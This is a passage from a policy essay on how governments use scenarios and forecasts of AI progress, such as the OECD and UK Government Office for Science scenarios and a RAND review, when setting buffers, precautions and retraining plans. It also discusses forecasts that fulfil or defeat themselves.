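Governments have moved away from single forecasts of AI progress, but their published ranges don't include probabilities. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, describes four possibilities for 2030: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The outcomes range from systems much like those of late 2025 to systems that broadly surpass people. Hobbs and colleagues consider all four plausible but assign no probabilities because the evidence is too uncertain.

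The Government Office for Science describes five scenarios without saying how likely each one is. British departments use them to check whether a policy would still work in each future, which is a simple form of robust decision making. Without probabilities, the scenarios can't supply the 75th percentile needed to set a buffer. The distance between them doesn't measure uncertainty either, because it depends on which scenarios the writers chose, as it does with climate scenarios. For the first edition, in 2023, the team reduced 32 combinations to 13 coherent ones, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

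The British health department used only three of the five scenarios, all with highly capable AI. It reasoned that advanced AI would exist in any case and the question was how the health system would use it. But this leaves out the side of the range where AI progress slows. A plan to recruit fewer radiologists, for example, might work in all three scenarios but fail if progress slowed. The government's main assessment of national security risks leaves out possibilities on the other side. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those with an annual likelihood below 1 in 100,000.

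In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues give the most explicit advice on how to use forecasts. They rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, and specific dates for AGI and forecasts of economic impact as weak ones. They recommend investments that are useful on any timeline, such as government expertise in testing AI systems. If a policy makes sense only on a particular timeline, they want officials to say so. For example, strict near-term safety rules depend on AGI coming soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs depends on it not coming soon.

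Sarma and colleagues would plan security around the shorter plausible timelines, because being unprepared is worse than preparing too early. This is the buffer argument without numbers. If being late were nine times as bad as being early by the same amount, the best date to prepare for would be the 10th percentile of the forecast. In Kokotajlo's distribution that is 2027, three years before the median.

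AI companies' safety frameworks mostly rely on thresholds rather than ranges, but a company still needs a forecast to decide how early to start building safeguards.

### Excuses, precautions and self-fulfilling forecasts

A politician who doesn't want to act can cite a wide forecast range as evidence that nobody knows what AI will do. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* rejects this excuse for delaying help to workers, and the buffer calculation supports that position as long as a missing retraining place does more harm than an unused one. People who argue for waiting because of its option value should have to say what they expect to learn and by when. Their argument is weak for retraining places, which are easy to cancel.

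Some people may use a wide range of forecast outcomes to justify any precaution at all. Sarma and colleagues point out that people can defend almost any amount of safety spending by appealing to unlikely catastrophes, while the harms of excessive rules are easy to overlook. These harms include compliance costs that favour large companies, obstacles to open-source development and research that never happens.

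For ordinary losses, the calculation limits how much precaution is justified. Even if a missing retraining place cost 99 times as much as an unused one, the government should provide only 240,000 places when the standard deviation is 60,000. For catastrophes the objection is much stronger. The result then depends on the probability of extreme outcomes, which nobody can measure, and on how bad the worst outcome is, so a small change in either can justify a very different budget. A forecast of spread does not solve this problem, so officials have to decide how much to spend on protection against catastrophes and then compare the precautions that money could buy, including the harm each might do.

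Finally, people's reactions to a forecast can change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers adopted it as a shared target, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast that AGI will arrive soon might similarly attract money and talent that bring it forward.

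A forecast of spread can prompt policies that narrow the range of outcomes. If a government sees a wide range for unemployment and extends benefits, laid-off workers can keep spending, so unemployment may rise less than it otherwise would. The forecast then looks too wide, even if it was right about what would have happened without the policy. Forecasters can reduce this confusion by stating which policies they assume. The Government Office for Science's scenarios, for example, assume no intervention by the British government. A department can use them to see what might happen if the government does nothing, but once the government acts, nobody can fairly judge them by what happens.
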